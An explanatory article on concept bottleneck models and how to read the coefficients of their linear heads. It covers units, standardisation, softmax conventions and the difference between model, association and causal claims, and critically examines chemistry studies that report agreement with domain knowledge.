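# Concept bottleneck models: checking linear models over interpretable concepts against domain knowledge

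## What a concept bottleneck model is

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a machine-learning model that makes predictions in two steps. It first estimates a set of named, human-readable properties of the input, called concepts, and then predicts the answer from those estimates alone. In many CBMs, the second step is a weighted sum with one weight per concept. Researchers in medicine and chemistry compare these weights with existing knowledge in their field and sometimes report a match as a sign that the model is sound. How strongly a match supports that conclusion depends on where the concepts and weights come from.

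The usual example is a knee X-ray. A conventional neural network takes in the pixels and puts out a grade for the severity of osteoarthritis, with nothing in between that a radiologist could check. A CBM for the same task has to go through a short list of findings, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The first stage, g, turns the image x into one number per finding, the concept scores. The second stage, f, turns the concept scores into a predicted grade ŷ:

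ŷ = f(g(x))

The bottleneck is the narrow middle layer, which may have only ten numbers when the X-ray has a quarter of a million pixels. f receives only those numbers, not the image. Usually g is a large neural network that nobody can interpret, while modellers keep f simple, so people can inspect a CBM only from the concepts onward.

The idea predates the name "concept bottleneck model", as two research groups had already built recognisers for faces and for animals in 2009 that predicted attributes first. Neural networks that learn to predict the answer directly from the input soon overtook them in accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the approach with modern networks and gave it its present form. The literature has grown quickly since then, and *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 100 papers, over 80%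 of which work only with images.

### Training the two stages

The original CBM needs training examples that include the input, the true value of each concept, and the target. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training on them.

Independent training fits g to predict the concept labels from the images and, separately, fits f to predict the target from the true concept labels. The two stages meet only when the model is in use, and f then receives g's estimates, which are noisier than the labels it learned from. Sequential training removes that mismatch. It fits g first, and f then learns from the scores that g actually produces. Joint training fits both stages at once by minimising one loss, summed over the training examples:

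loss = ℓ(f(g(x)), y) + λ · Σⱼ ℓⱼ(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

Here y is the true target, cⱼ is the true value of concept j, ℓ measures the error on the target and ℓⱼ measures the error on concept j. The weight λ sets how much the concept errors count. As λ falls to zero, the model becomes an ordinary network whose middle layer need not represent the concepts. As λ grows without limit, joint training approaches the sequential scheme. At intermediate values, training can move g's concept scores away from their labels when that improves the target prediction. This can improve accuracy, but it is also one source of leakage, which is information about the target that a concept score carries but that isn't part of the concept's meaning.

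CBMs also differ in what they pass to f. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) gives the current definitions for concepts that are either present or absent. A hard CBM passes on a yes or no for each concept. A soft CBM passes on the predicted probability, such as 0.7 for "bone spur". Soft scores carry more information, some of it unintended, and Park notes that restricting scores to yes or no often lowers accuracy. In Park's own experiments, the difference was small. Hard CBMs reached 67.3% accuracy and soft CBMs 67.5% on a standard bird-identification task, and 38.0% and 39.3% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Most published CBMs use continuous scores, according to Knab and colleagues. A continuous score is also the natural choice for a quantity such as a molecule's polar surface area.

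### The founding study

Koh and colleagues tested the design on two datasets. The first held 36,369 knee X-ray observations from 4,172 patients who had osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. The target was the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, radiologists' standard measure of severity, which the researchers condensed to a scale of 0 to 3. The ten concepts were radiologists' ratings of bone spurs, joint space narrowing and sclerosis (hardening of the bone) at different places in the knee. The second dataset, CUB, held 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The crowdworkers who labelled these attributes often disagreed, so the researchers gave every bird of a species the same labels, chosen by majority vote within that species.

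The table gives the errors on held-out data. RMSE, the root mean square error, measures the typical size of an error. The concept errors in the last row come from linear probes, which are simple models trained on a finished standard network to predict the concepts from its internal activations.

| Model | Arthritis grade (RMSE) | Bird species (share wrong) | Arthritis concepts (RMSE) | Bird concepts (share wrong) |
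|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 0.435 | 0.240 | 0.529 | 0.034 |
| Sequential CBM | 0.418 | 0.243 | 0.527 | 0.034 |
| Joint CBM | 0.418 | 0.199 | 0.543 | 0.031 |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 0.175 | 0.680 | 0.093 |

On the X-rays, the bottleneck did not make predictions worse, and the sequential and joint models did slightly better than the standard network. On the birds, it lowered accuracy by two to seven percentage points. The X-ray concepts, however, nearly define the target, because radiologists use these findings to assign the grade. Few scientific problems come with such a list. The concept scores are also far from perfect. Koh and colleagues scaled the arthritis concepts to a standard deviation of one, so an RMSE of 0.53 means that a typical score is off by about half a standard deviation.

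Koh and colleagues mainly wanted to know what happens when a person corrects the model. They simulated a radiologist who replaces wrong concept scores with the true values, after which f computes a new grade. Correcting two of the ten concepts cut the error on the arthritis grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independently trained model did best, as expected, since its f had learned from true values. Corrections also helped on the birds, but a large gain required correcting several groups of attributes, partly because the researchers picked the groups at random. They call the bird figures optimistic because the simulated expert never errs and all birds of a species share one set of labels.

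Two of Koh and colleagues' side experiments bear on how far one can trust the middle layer. In the first, they trained a joint X-ray model with λ set to 0.01 instead of the 1 used in their main model. Replacing its predicted concept values with the true ones made the final predictions slightly worse, so f was relying on something in the concept scores other than what their names describe. In the second, they replaced the small three-layer network that served as f in the X-ray model with a single linear layer. Accuracy before any correction stayed about the same, but corrections helped less, and they could not explain why.

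Correcting a concept score changes a number inside the model. The result shows how the model responds, which may differ from how the knee would respond. "Concept Bottleneck Models" uses swelling as an example. Suppose that swelling goes along with arthritis but does not cause it. A CBM can still use swelling as a good predictor, and correcting a wrong swelling score can still improve the grade, although inducing swelling in a patient would not cause arthritis.

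### Concepts without hand labelling

Collecting ten radiological ratings for each of 36,000 X-rays is expensive, and most datasets have no comparable ratings. Much of the later work is on cheaper ways to get concept scores.

In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) start from a trained network and keep its weights fixed. The network turns each image into an embedding, a long list of numbers. For each concept, they collect images that show it and images that don't (50 pairs in their experiments) and find the boundary that best separates the two groups of embeddings. The direction perpendicular to that boundary represents the concept, and an image's concept score measures how far its embedding lies along that direction. A linear layer then predicts the target from these scores. The example images can come from a different dataset, so the training data needs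 no concept labels. With eight concepts taken from another collection of skin images, the post-hoc CBM separated malignant from benign lesions almost as well as the original network (0.947 against 0.963, where 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance). On CIFAR-100, where its 170 concepts were too coarse for the classes, accuracy fell from 70% to 52%. For such cases, they offer a hybrid version with a second path that bypasses the concepts. It recovers most of the accuracy, but the concept weights then describe only part of the model.

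CLIP, a model from OpenAI, removes even the need for example images. It maps images and phrases into the same space, so the vector for the phrase "stripes" can serve as the direction for that concept. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found this less reliable for specialist concepts such as the blue-whitish veil, a sign of melanoma.

Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, also automated the choice of concepts. They asked the language model GPT-3 to list the most important features for recognising each class, the things commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. They then filtered out phrases that were too long, too similar to a class name or to each other, or absent from the training images. Next they trained a linear layer on top of a frozen network so that each concept's score tracked, across images, CLIP's rating of how well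 the image fits the phrase, and they dropped the concepts for which this failed. Finally, they added a sparse linear layer, in which most weights are exactly zero. The resulting model reached 72% accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark with a thousand classes, against 76% for the standard network. The concept labels are called surrogate labels because another model produced them, and Oikarinen and colleagues advise against the method for small specialist datasets, such as medical ones, that already have human concept labels. Another weakness is that two linear layers in a row amount to a single linear layer. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that in purely linear models of this type, random strings can replace the concepts with almost no change in accuracy.

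Some methods also use the language model to influence the weights. *Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) uses short descriptions written by GPT-3 as concepts and CLIP's ratings as scores. Before training, the weight between a class and a concept is set higher if GPT-3 proposed that concept for that class. This helps when there are only a few images per class, but it also makes the weights agree with received knowledge before the model has learned anything from the data. The method also converts all weights to positive numbers, so their signs can't be checked against domain knowledge.

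Concepts that describe molecules are more often numbers than yes-or-no labels. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Molecular Concept Generation and Labeling with Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 propose properties relevant to a task such as predicting solubility. They got the values by asking the language model directly, having it write code to compute them, or having it call RDKit, a standard chemistry program. They then fitted a simple model, discarded the concepts that contributed little, and asked for replacements. After three rounds, the typical error on a benchmark of 642 molecules was 2.07, slightly below the 2.15 of the better of two neural networks that work on the molecular structure itself. The 2.07 came from the best of several model types, which included linear models, decision trees and small neural networks.

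### Why the last stage is often linear

The definition does not require f to be linear, but Knab and colleagues find that linear layers are by far the most common choice. This is partly because fitting a sparse linear layer to fixed concept scores is a standard problem with efficient solutions, and a simple f is often accurate enough when the concepts are good. The larger reason is that a linear layer is easy to read. It has one coefficient per concept and adds up the products of coefficient and score, whereas a deep network would bring back the opacity that the concepts were supposed to remove. *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (2026) names this apparent one-to-one match between features and weights as the main reason people regard linear models as interpretable.

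Sparse weights also make the model easier to check. The ImageNet model of Oikarinen and colleagues has 4,505 concepts, but each class uses only 25 to 35 of them, few enough for a person to read through. "Citrus fruit" has a large weight for both orange and lemon, and the colour concepts distinguish the two.

The promised benefit for scientists is that an expert can read the coefficients and see whether the model's reasoning matches the science. Yuksekgonul and colleagues give the standard example, a skin-lesion model in which blue-whitish veils, atypical pigment networks and irregular streaks counted towards malignancy, while typical pigment networks and regular streaks counted towards a benign lesion. They call these associations "consistent with medical knowledge" and suggest that the expert change any weight that looks wrong.

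They tested a version of that suggestion with 30 machine-learning practitioners and researchers. The models had learned from misleading photographs; in one case, every training picture of a keyboard also contained a cat. Each participant looked at the ten concepts with the largest positive weights and deleted those that made no sense. On new pictures without the misleading object, average accuracy for the affected class rose from 62% to 72%, while deleting the same number of concepts at random lowered it slightly. So reading the weights can expose a real fault. However, the task was easy, since anyone knows that a cat is not part of a keyboard, and using that knowledge was bound to improve accuracy on these test pictures.

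Scientists usually want more from coefficients than Yuksekgonul and colleagues promise for their concept weights. *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* states that in physics, coefficients should have physically meaningful signs and magnitudes, and similar features should not receive large weights of opposite sign. Yuksekgonul and colleagues caution that their weights may not reflect a concept's causal effect, and that estimating this effect would require accounting for how the concepts interact.

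## What a coefficient on a concept says

The meaning of a coefficient follows from the formula of the linear head. With K concepts, the prediction is

ŷ = b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_K c_K

where c_k is the score of concept k, w_k is its coefficient and b is a constant called the intercept. If c_k rises by one unit and every other score stays the same, ŷ changes by exactly w_k. Statisticians call w_k a partial coefficient for this reason. It depends on which other concepts are in the model, so adding or dropping a concept can change it.

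For a numerical target, w_k is the change in the predicted target for each additional unit of the concept. For a yes-or-no target, such as whether a compound is toxic, the weighted sum usually gives the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability. Each additional unit of the concept then adds w_k to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by e^(w_k). The sign of w_k determines whether the probability rises or falls, but the size of the change also depends on the starting probability. For example, a coefficient of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds, which raises a probability of 1% to 2%, 50% to 67%, and 90% to 95%.

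A coefficient's meaning depends on what one unit of the concept is, which is not always obvious. The bird model of Koh and colleagues has a single linear layer with 22,400 weights, one for each pair of attribute and species. Under independent training, the layer learned from zeros and ones, so one unit is the difference between an absent and a present attribute. Under sequential and joint training, the layer received the log-odds of each attribute. One unit then raises an attribute's probability from 50% to 73%, for example, and going from 1% to 99% takes about nine units. A weight of 0.5 on the same attribute therefore means something quite different under independent training than under the other two methods.

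### Units and standard deviations

A well-known solubility equation shows how much the units matter. Delaney (2004), in *ESOL*, fitted a linear regression to 2,874 measured solubilities, starting from nine molecular properties. Four of them made it into the final equation, which Walters (2018), in *Predicting Aqueous Solubility*, a post on the blog Practical Cheminformatics, and the project documentation DiaDEM's *Solubility* both give as

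log S = 0.16 − 0.74 AP − 0.63 cLogP + 0.066 RB − 0.0062 MW

S is the solubility in water in moles per litre, and the logarithm has base 10. cLogP is a calculated value for how strongly a compound prefers octanol, an oily alcohol, to water, also on a base-10 logarithmic scale. MW is the molecular weight in daltons, RB is the number of rotatable bonds, and AP is the aromatic proportion, the share of non-hydrogen atoms that belong to aromatic rings. The equation is older than the name "concept bottleneck model" but has the same form, in which properties are computed from the structure and then combined in a weighted sum. Even the first stage is partly learned because, as Walters points out, cLogP comes from a model fitted to a large body of data.

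Because the target is a logarithm, one more unit of cLogP cuts the predicted solubility to about 23% of its previous value, and one more rotatable bond raises it by 16%. *Icospherical Chemical Objects (ICOs) allow for chemical data augmentation* (2023) reports that the equation accounts for 69% of the variance in log S, while Walters puts the figure at 74%.

The size of a coefficient depends on the unit of its concept. The coefficient of cLogP is about a hundred times larger in magnitude than that of molecular weight, which is measured in daltons. A dalton is roughly the mass of one hydrogen atom, and molecules in the data commonly differ by a hundred daltons. If weight were measured in kilodaltons, its coefficient would be −6.2, about ten times that of cLogP, and every prediction would stay the same.

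Multiplying each coefficient by its concept's standard deviation makes the coefficients comparable, because each product is the change in the prediction when that concept rises by a typical amount. The standard deviations below come from hossainlab's *ESOL* notebook, which uses 1,144 molecules from Delaney's public data and properties from RDKit. The last column gives the slope of log S on each concept alone, calculated from the correlations in the same notebook.

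| Concept | Delaney's coefficient | Standard deviation | Coefficient × standard deviation | Slope, other concepts ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cLogP | −0.63 | 1.87 | −1.18 | −0.93 |
| Molecular weight | −0.0062 | 102.6 | −0.64 | −0.013 |
| Rotatable bonds | +0.066 | 2.63 | +0.17 | −0.19 |
| Aromatic proportion | −0.74 | 0.34 | −0.25 | −1.64 |

Standardisation shrinks the hundredfold gap between the coefficients on cLogP and molecular weight to less than twofold. Aromatic proportion has the largest raw coefficient and molecular weight the smallest, but after standardisation the order is cLogP, molecular weight, aromatic proportion, rotatable bonds, which is also the order of significance that Delaney reported.

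A standardised coefficient describes a concept's role in one dataset. If a company's compounds all weigh between 400 and 500 daltons, molecular weight has a small standard deviation, so its standardised coefficient is small even if the equation is unchanged. Similarly, a yes-or-no concept present in 1% of inputs has a standard deviation of 0.1, against 0.5 for one present in half of them, so a rare but decisive concept can look unimportant.

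Units also affect the fitting when the modeller uses a penalty. Fuetterer, Nalenz and colleagues (2025) describe the two common kinds in *A powerful penalized multinomial logistic regression approach*. The lasso adds the sum of the absolute coefficients to the training loss, and ridge regression adds the sum of their squares. Under either penalty, a coefficient of 0.0062 per dalton adds almost nothing to the loss, while the equivalent 6.2 per kilodalton adds a great deal. The choice of unit can therefore affect how far a coefficient shrinks, or whether the lasso sets it to zero. Standardising the scores before fitting removes this dependence on units.

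### What stays fixed

The last column of the table shows marginal associations, which ignore the other concepts. For cLogP, the marginal slope is −0.93, steeper than Delaney's −0.63. One reason is that molecules with a higher cLogP also tend to be heavier, and the marginal slope includes the lower solubility that goes with the extra weight.

The accounting is exact when both slopes come from a least-squares fit to the same data. A concept's marginal slope equals its own coefficient plus, for every other concept, that concept's coefficient times its average change per unit of the first. Walters refitted the equation to Delaney's public data with RDKit's properties and obtained

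log S = 0.26 − 0.42 AP − 0.74 LogP + 0.0034 RB − 0.0066 MW

The marginal slope of −0.93 for LogP is its coefficient of −0.74 plus the contributions of the concepts that vary with it. In these data, a molecule with one more unit of LogP is on average 26 daltons heavier, which contributes −0.17. Its aromatic proportion is also higher, which contributes −0.02, and rotatable bonds add almost nothing.

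Molecules with more rotatable bonds are less soluble on average, yet the coefficient on rotatable bonds is positive. These molecules also tend to be heavier and oilier, and the coefficient holds those properties fixed. The refit cut the coefficient from 0.066 to 0.0034, about a twentieth of its former size. Walters notes that programs often differ considerably in how they count rotatable bonds, so two models can use the same concept name for different numbers.

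Knowledge from chemistry also comes with its own conditions. The General Solubility Equation, a standard formula for estimating solubility, is

log S = 0.5 − 0.01 (MP − 25) − log P

where MP is the melting point in degrees Celsius. *Prediction of aqueous intrinsic solubility of druglike molecules using Random Forest regression* describes it as resting on thermodynamics and needing no training. Its slope on log P is −1 for molecules with the same melting point. According to *Can small drugs predict the intrinsic aqueous solubility*, Hansch and coworkers found slopes of −1.0 for aromatic liquids, −1.22 for alkyl halides and −1.24 for alkanes. Delaney's −0.63 does not contradict any of these figures, because it compares molecules with the same weight, number of rotatable bonds and aromatic proportion. All the slopes are negative, so a chemist can check the sign fairly safely. Checking the size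 takes a principle that states what stays fixed, and "oily molecules dissolve poorly" does not.

The same caution applies to concepts missing from an equation. Delaney also tried polar surface area and counts of hydrogen-bond donors and acceptors, but left them out, which implies that they added little once the other four were in the equation. Because cLogP already reflects much of a molecule's polarity, their absence doesn't mean that polarity has no bearing on solubility.

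### Contributions to one prediction

A concept's coefficient, w_k, is the same for every input, while its contribution, w_k × c_k, depends on the input's concept score, c_k. For *GlassMol*, Rivera, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a molecular CBM on 40 concepts that GPT-4 had picked from 200 RDKit properties. Its linear head predicts yes-or-no outcomes such as liver injury, and the log-odds for a molecule are exactly the intercept plus the 40 contributions. They suggest that chemists use the contributions to check whether the model's reasoning fits established chemistry. The sum is exact for the concept scores the network estimated, but these can differ from the molecule's true properties.

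Two molecules from the solubility notebook show how contributions differ from coefficients. The table applies Delaney's equation to their RDKit values.

| Concept | Molecule A: score | Molecule A: contribution | Molecule B: score | Molecule B: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cLogP | 5.27 | −3.32 | 1.85 | −1.16 |
| Molecular weight | 349 | −2.17 | 360 | −2.23 |
| Rotatable bonds | 5 | +0.33 | 3 | +0.20 |
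| Aromatic proportion | 0.46 | −0.34 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted log S (with intercept) | | −5.34 | | −3.04 |
| Measured log S | | −6.03 | | −3.85 |

cLogP has the largest contribution for molecule A, and molecular weight has the largest for molecule B, although the coefficients are the same. The aromatic proportion contributes nothing to B because B has no aromatic atoms.

These contributions compare each molecule with one whose scores are all zero, which cannot exist because molecular weight is never zero. A more natural baseline is the average molecule in the data, which has a cLogP of 2.45. With that baseline, cLogP contributes +0.38 to molecule B instead of −1.16, because B is less oily than average. The intercept changes to compensate, so the prediction stays the same. The sign of a contribution, unlike the sign of a coefficient, therefore depends on the baseline, and anyone comparing a contribution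 with domain knowledge has to know which baseline the modeller used.

### Classifiers with many classes

A model that chooses among many classes, such as 200 bird species, usually has one set of coefficients per class. It computes a sum z_r = b_r + w_r · c for each class r, where w_r · c stands for the weighted sum of all concept scores with that class's coefficients. The softmax function turns the sums into probabilities:

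P(r) = exp(z_r) / Σ_s exp(z_s)

Adding the same list of numbers, a, to the coefficients of every class adds a · c to each z_r. This multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator in the softmax by exp(a · c), which cancels, so all probabilities stay the same for every possible input. The predictions therefore determine only the differences between the classes' coefficients.

The University of Edinburgh's *w6c softmax regression* course notes show that with two classes, the softmax formula reduces to ordinary logistic regression, whose single set of coefficients is the difference between the two classes' weights. The sign of a coefficient in a model of malignant and benign lesions is therefore well defined. With three or more classes, the sign of a single weight depends on a convention. *w6c softmax and robust regressions* (Murray and Onken, 2019) gives two ways to choose one version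 of the weights: set one class's weights to zero, making it the reference class, or add a penalty.

Suppose a model uses the concept "yellow breast" to distinguish three species. The table shows three sets of weights. The differences between species are the same in each set, so the predictions are also the same.

| Convention | Species A | Species B | Species C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species C as reference | 5 | +1 | 0 |
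| Lasso penalty | 4 | 0 | −1 |
| Ridge penalty | 3 | −1 | −2 |

Among all versions of the weights with the same differences between classes, the sum of absolute values is smallest when the middle weight is zero, and the sum of squares is smallest when the weights average zero. Penalizing either sum would also shrink the differences, an effect the table leaves out. A yellow breast counts for species B, counts against it or has no weight, depending on a technical choice. *Regularization Paths for Generalized Linear Models via Coordinate Descent* (Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2010) presents algorithms that offer both penalties and mixtures of them, so one software setting can change the sign of a weight. A penalty that acts only on differences between classes, such as the one Fuetterer and colleagues describe, can't select among these versions, because adding the same list of weights to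 every class leaves the penalty unchanged.

A weight of zero is easy to misread here. A small increase in concept k changes the probability of class r at the rate

P(r) × (w_rk − w̄_k)

where w̄_k is the average of all classes' weights on that concept, with each class counted in proportion to its current probability. If the model gives A, B and C probabilities of 5%, 15% and 80%, a slightly higher score for "yellow breast" raises the probability of B, mostly at the expense of C. At 50%, 25% and 25%, it lowers the probability of B, because A gains more. This holds for all three rows of the table, including the one where B's weight is zero.

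Comparative domain knowledge can still be used to check such a model. An ornithologist can check whether a yellow breast favours species A over B, because the difference between the two species' weights is the same under every convention. But the fact that species B has a yellow breast doesn't imply that its weight should be positive, unless the convention gives positive weights that meaning.

### Claims about the model, the data and the world

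People use the same coefficient to make three different claims. The most modest describes how the model computes its output. For example, Delaney's equation subtracts 0.63 for each unit of cLogP. This is true by construction, however poor the data were, and stating it requires only the formula, the units and, for a model with many classes, the convention used for its coefficients. Chemists can check the coefficient against what they know only if the score called cLogP measures what they mean by the term. A match then shows that the model combines properties in a way a chemist would accept.

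A stronger claim, about association, is that among molecules like these with equal weight, rotatable bonds and aromatic proportion, those with a higher cLogP are less soluble. Supporting it requires a sample that represents those molecules, enough data to estimate the coefficient with reasonable precision, and a nearly linear relationship. The claim can be checked against domain knowledge only if that knowledge concerns the same comparison in a similar population. The population matters because slopes can differ between chemical families, as Hansch's do.

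The strongest claim is the causal one, that changing a molecule to raise its cLogP would make it less soluble. Supporting this claim requires an experiment, or defensible assumptions about everything else that could produce the association. The change must also be one that someone can make. Attaching a new group to a molecule usually changes its weight as well as its cLogP, so the coefficient of cLogP alone does not predict the result.

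*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) retells a medical case that shows how the three claims differ. A model for predicting death from pneumonia assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The model did compute risk this way, and the association was correct, since these patients died less often because they received more aggressive treatment. But the causal claim that asthma protects against dying of pneumonia is false, and a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first could have done harm. A doctor who compared the coefficient's sign with medical knowledge would rightly have objected, even though the model described its data accurately.

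### Whether linear models are easier to understand

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues for using a readable model instead of the common alternative of keeping an opaque model and fitting a second, simpler one to imitate it. Rudin objects that the imitation cannot be completely faithful, because if it were, it could replace the original. If an imitation is wrong 10% of the time, users don't know when. Even a close imitation can rely on different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of rearrest. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its outputs, found that race mattered, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race, except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. The race coefficient belonged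 to ProPublica's model, not to COMPAS, whereas the coefficients of a CBM's linear head are the ones that produce its predictions.

Rudin also disputes that readable models must be less accurate, particularly when the data consist of meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Because the researchers could interpret the results, they found errors in the data and false assumptions, and correcting these improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

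For a CBM, this argument covers only the second stage, not the opaque network that estimates the concepts. Rudin also treats an explanation of a model as an account of how the model works, not of how the world works. The argument therefore supports reading coefficients as descriptions of the model, but claims about association and cause need other evidence.

Lipton doubts that linear models are generally easier to understand, and distinguishes several meanings of "understand". One is that a person can work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. By that standard, a linear model with thousands of inputs can be harder to understand than a small neural network. A person could work through the ImageNet model of Oikarinen and colleagues for a single class, which uses 25 to 35 concepts, but not for a thousand classes at once. Rudin, who favours sparse models, cites a limit of about seven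 items that people can handle together. GlassMol uses 40 concepts, well above that limit.

Interpretability can also refer to how a model is trained. Lipton says linear models have an advantage here because fitting them provably leads to a unique solution. A CBM keeps this advantage if the modeller fits the head on fixed concept scores with a suitable penalty, but loses it if the modeller trains the head and the neural network jointly.

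*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) defines one class of models as more interpretable than another if a computer can more easily answer questions about why a model in that class classified an input as it did. Under standard assumptions, linear models are strictly more interpretable than neural networks by this definition, which gives the common view a formal defence. For example, to find the fewest concepts that would have to change to reverse a decision by a linear head with yes-or-no concepts, a computer can sort the concepts by how far changing each would move the sum and go down the list. But this definition measures the work of obtaining an explanation, and a short, exact explanation can still mislead a person who reads too much into it.

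Comparing a model with domain knowledge relies on Lipton's remaining sense of understanding, that each part of the model has an intuitive meaning. This requires understandable inputs, which rules out anonymous or heavily engineered features. Named concepts are meant to meet this requirement, but their weights can still be fragile. In Lipton's example, the association between flu vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Both coefficients are easy to read, and each can be correct given the other features in its model.

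## How researchers compare coefficients with scientific knowledge

In published comparisons, researchers usually fit a model, pick out the concepts with the largest coefficients, state the sign they expect for each one based on the science, and report that the signs agree. They have choices to make at every step, including which of several fitted models to interpret, how many coefficients to discuss, where to look for the expected signs, and what to do about a coefficient that makes no sense.

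Chemists worked this way decades before anyone spoke of concept bottleneck models. Their quantitative structure-activity relationships (QSARs) predict how a compound behaves from numbers that describe its structure, often with a linear equation. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that also coordinates chemical safety rules, collected several examples for regulators. One of them, in OECD's *Guidance Document on the Validation of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2007), is an equation that Hansch and coworkers published in 1977 for how strongly 25 esters bind to the enzyme papain:

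log(1/K) = 1.03 π₃ + 0.57 σ + 0.61 MR₄ + 3.8

The left side rises as binding gets stronger. π₃ measures the oiliness of the group at position 3 of the ester, σ measures how strongly the attached groups pull electrons towards themselves, and MR₄ roughly measures the bulk of the group at position 4. The positive coefficient on σ made sense because papain binds these esters through an electron-rich sulfur group, which should bind more strongly to electron-poor partners. Hansch and coworkers also concluded that bulk, not oiliness, mattered at position 4. They could separate the two effects because bulk and oiliness were uncorrelated in their set of esters.

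Some coefficients in this older literature have signs that are hard to explain. The OECD guidance also reproduces a 1992 equation for how strongly 88 aromatic amines cause mutations in bacteria. Its coefficient on the energy of the highest occupied orbital is positive, which seemed reasonable because compounds with a high value are easier to oxidise, so cells can more readily turn them into mutagens. Its coefficient on the energy of the lowest unoccupied orbital is negative, and according to the guidance, nobody could offer a simple explanation for this.

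### Hydration free energy in AutoMolCo

Zhang and colleagues used a system called AutoMolCo to have a language model propose and label molecular concepts. In one test, they predicted hydration free energy, the change in free energy when a molecule moves from a gas into water. A more negative value means the molecule goes into water more readily.

Zhang and colleagues discuss three concepts, using the coefficients of a linear regression after three rounds of refinement. Molecules with more hydrogen bond donors can form more bonds with water, and a larger polar surface area also allows more interaction with water, so both coefficients should be negative. Zhang and colleagues report that they are. Both expectations are sound, but the paper supports the second only loosely, mentioning permeability and citing a study of successful drugs for the central nervous system, which concerns a different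 property.

The third concept, the number of rotatable bonds, has a positive coefficient. Zhang and colleagues first explain that rotatable bonds make a molecule flexible, which lets it take up shapes that "enhance interactions with water molecules". This effect alone would make hydration more favourable and the coefficient negative. They then write that the same flexibility can make hydration less favourable by destabilising the shell of water around the molecule, which fits the positive coefficient. They don't explain why the second effect should be larger, so the same two effects could have been used to explain either sign. They still count this coefficient as agreement with domain knowledge.

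The coefficient for rotatable bonds holds the model's other concepts fixed, which leads to a different expectation. If two molecules have the same polar surface area and the same number of hydrogen-bond donors, the one with more rotatable bonds will often have a longer hydrocarbon chain, which interacts only weakly with water. That would predict a positive sign without relying on flexibility. Testing this explanation would require knowing the other concepts in the model and checking how they vary with rotatable bonds.

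It is also unclear how much the model needs the number of rotatable bonds. Zhang and colleagues describe it as one of three significant concepts, but an earlier passage lists it among the concepts that refinement removed. Experts remark that the removed concepts contributed less to the predictions or were correlated with ones that stayed. The two passages may describe different runs.

AutoMolCo's headline error on this benchmark, 2.07, may not come from a linear model, so the readable coefficients and the headline accuracy may belong to different models. The linear models in the paper's tables have errors of 2.5 to 3.3, compared with 2.15 for the better graph network, a neural network that works directly on the molecular structure. No linear model in the tables beats the better graph network on the paper's other three molecular benchmarks either.

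### Blood-brain barrier penetration

The contrast between agreement and accuracy is sharper in AutoMolCo's model of the blood-brain barrier, which keeps many substances in the blood from entering the brain. The task is to predict which of the dataset's 2,039 molecules get through. Zhang and colleagues discuss a logistic regression's largest positive coefficient, 1.97 for logP (a measure of oiliness), and its largest negative coefficient, −4.36 for the number of hydrogen bond acceptors. Both signs are as expected, because oily molecules cross fatty membranes more easily and molecules with many acceptors cross them less easily. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these findings "validate the CM's alignment with established biochemical principles", where CM stands for concept-based model.

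Zhang and colleagues measure accuracy with the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen molecule that gets through above one that does not. A score of 50 is equivalent to guessing, and 100 is perfect. Their linear models score between about 53 and 60, depending on how the language model labelled the concepts and on the number of refinement rounds. The best concept-based model of any type scored 65.3, and the better of the two graph networks scored 69.7. They do not state which linear model supplied the two coefficients, but every linear model they list ranks new molecules only slightly better than guessing. The test set is about a tenth of the data, so chance could move these scores by several points.

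The two results are compatible because a model can have the right sign on two concepts and still miss most of what decides whether a molecule enters the brain. The test was also hard because its molecules had different core structures from the training molecules, which the coefficients may describe better. But the agreement in sign did not show that the model could predict brain penetration for a new kind of molecule, which was the model's purpose.

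The comparison also covers only the signs of the coefficients. The biochemical principle is that more hydrogen bond acceptors hinder penetration, but it doesn't specify by how much, so a coefficient of −0.04 would have agreed with it as well as −4.36 did. If the concepts were in their natural units, −4.36 would mean that each additional acceptor divides the odds of penetration by about 78. If Zhang and colleagues had standardised the concepts, the same factor would apply to an increase of one standard deviation. They do not state which scale applies, and they quote both coefficients without a standard error.

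Even the concept values are uncertain in this dataset. Zhang and colleagues compared the language model's labels with the true values for the concepts they could check. The labels correlated at 0.7 or higher for 6% of these concepts when the model received only the molecules' names, and for 69% when it received their structures in written form.

Comparisons with scientific knowledge can be selective. A decision tree for the same task classes molecules as very likely to enter the brain if they have a polar surface area between 107 and 176 square ångströms and more than 23 carbon atoms. Chemists would expect the barrier to keep out large, polar molecules. Zhang and colleagues describe the rule but don't compare it with this expectation, although they make such a comparison for the two coefficients.

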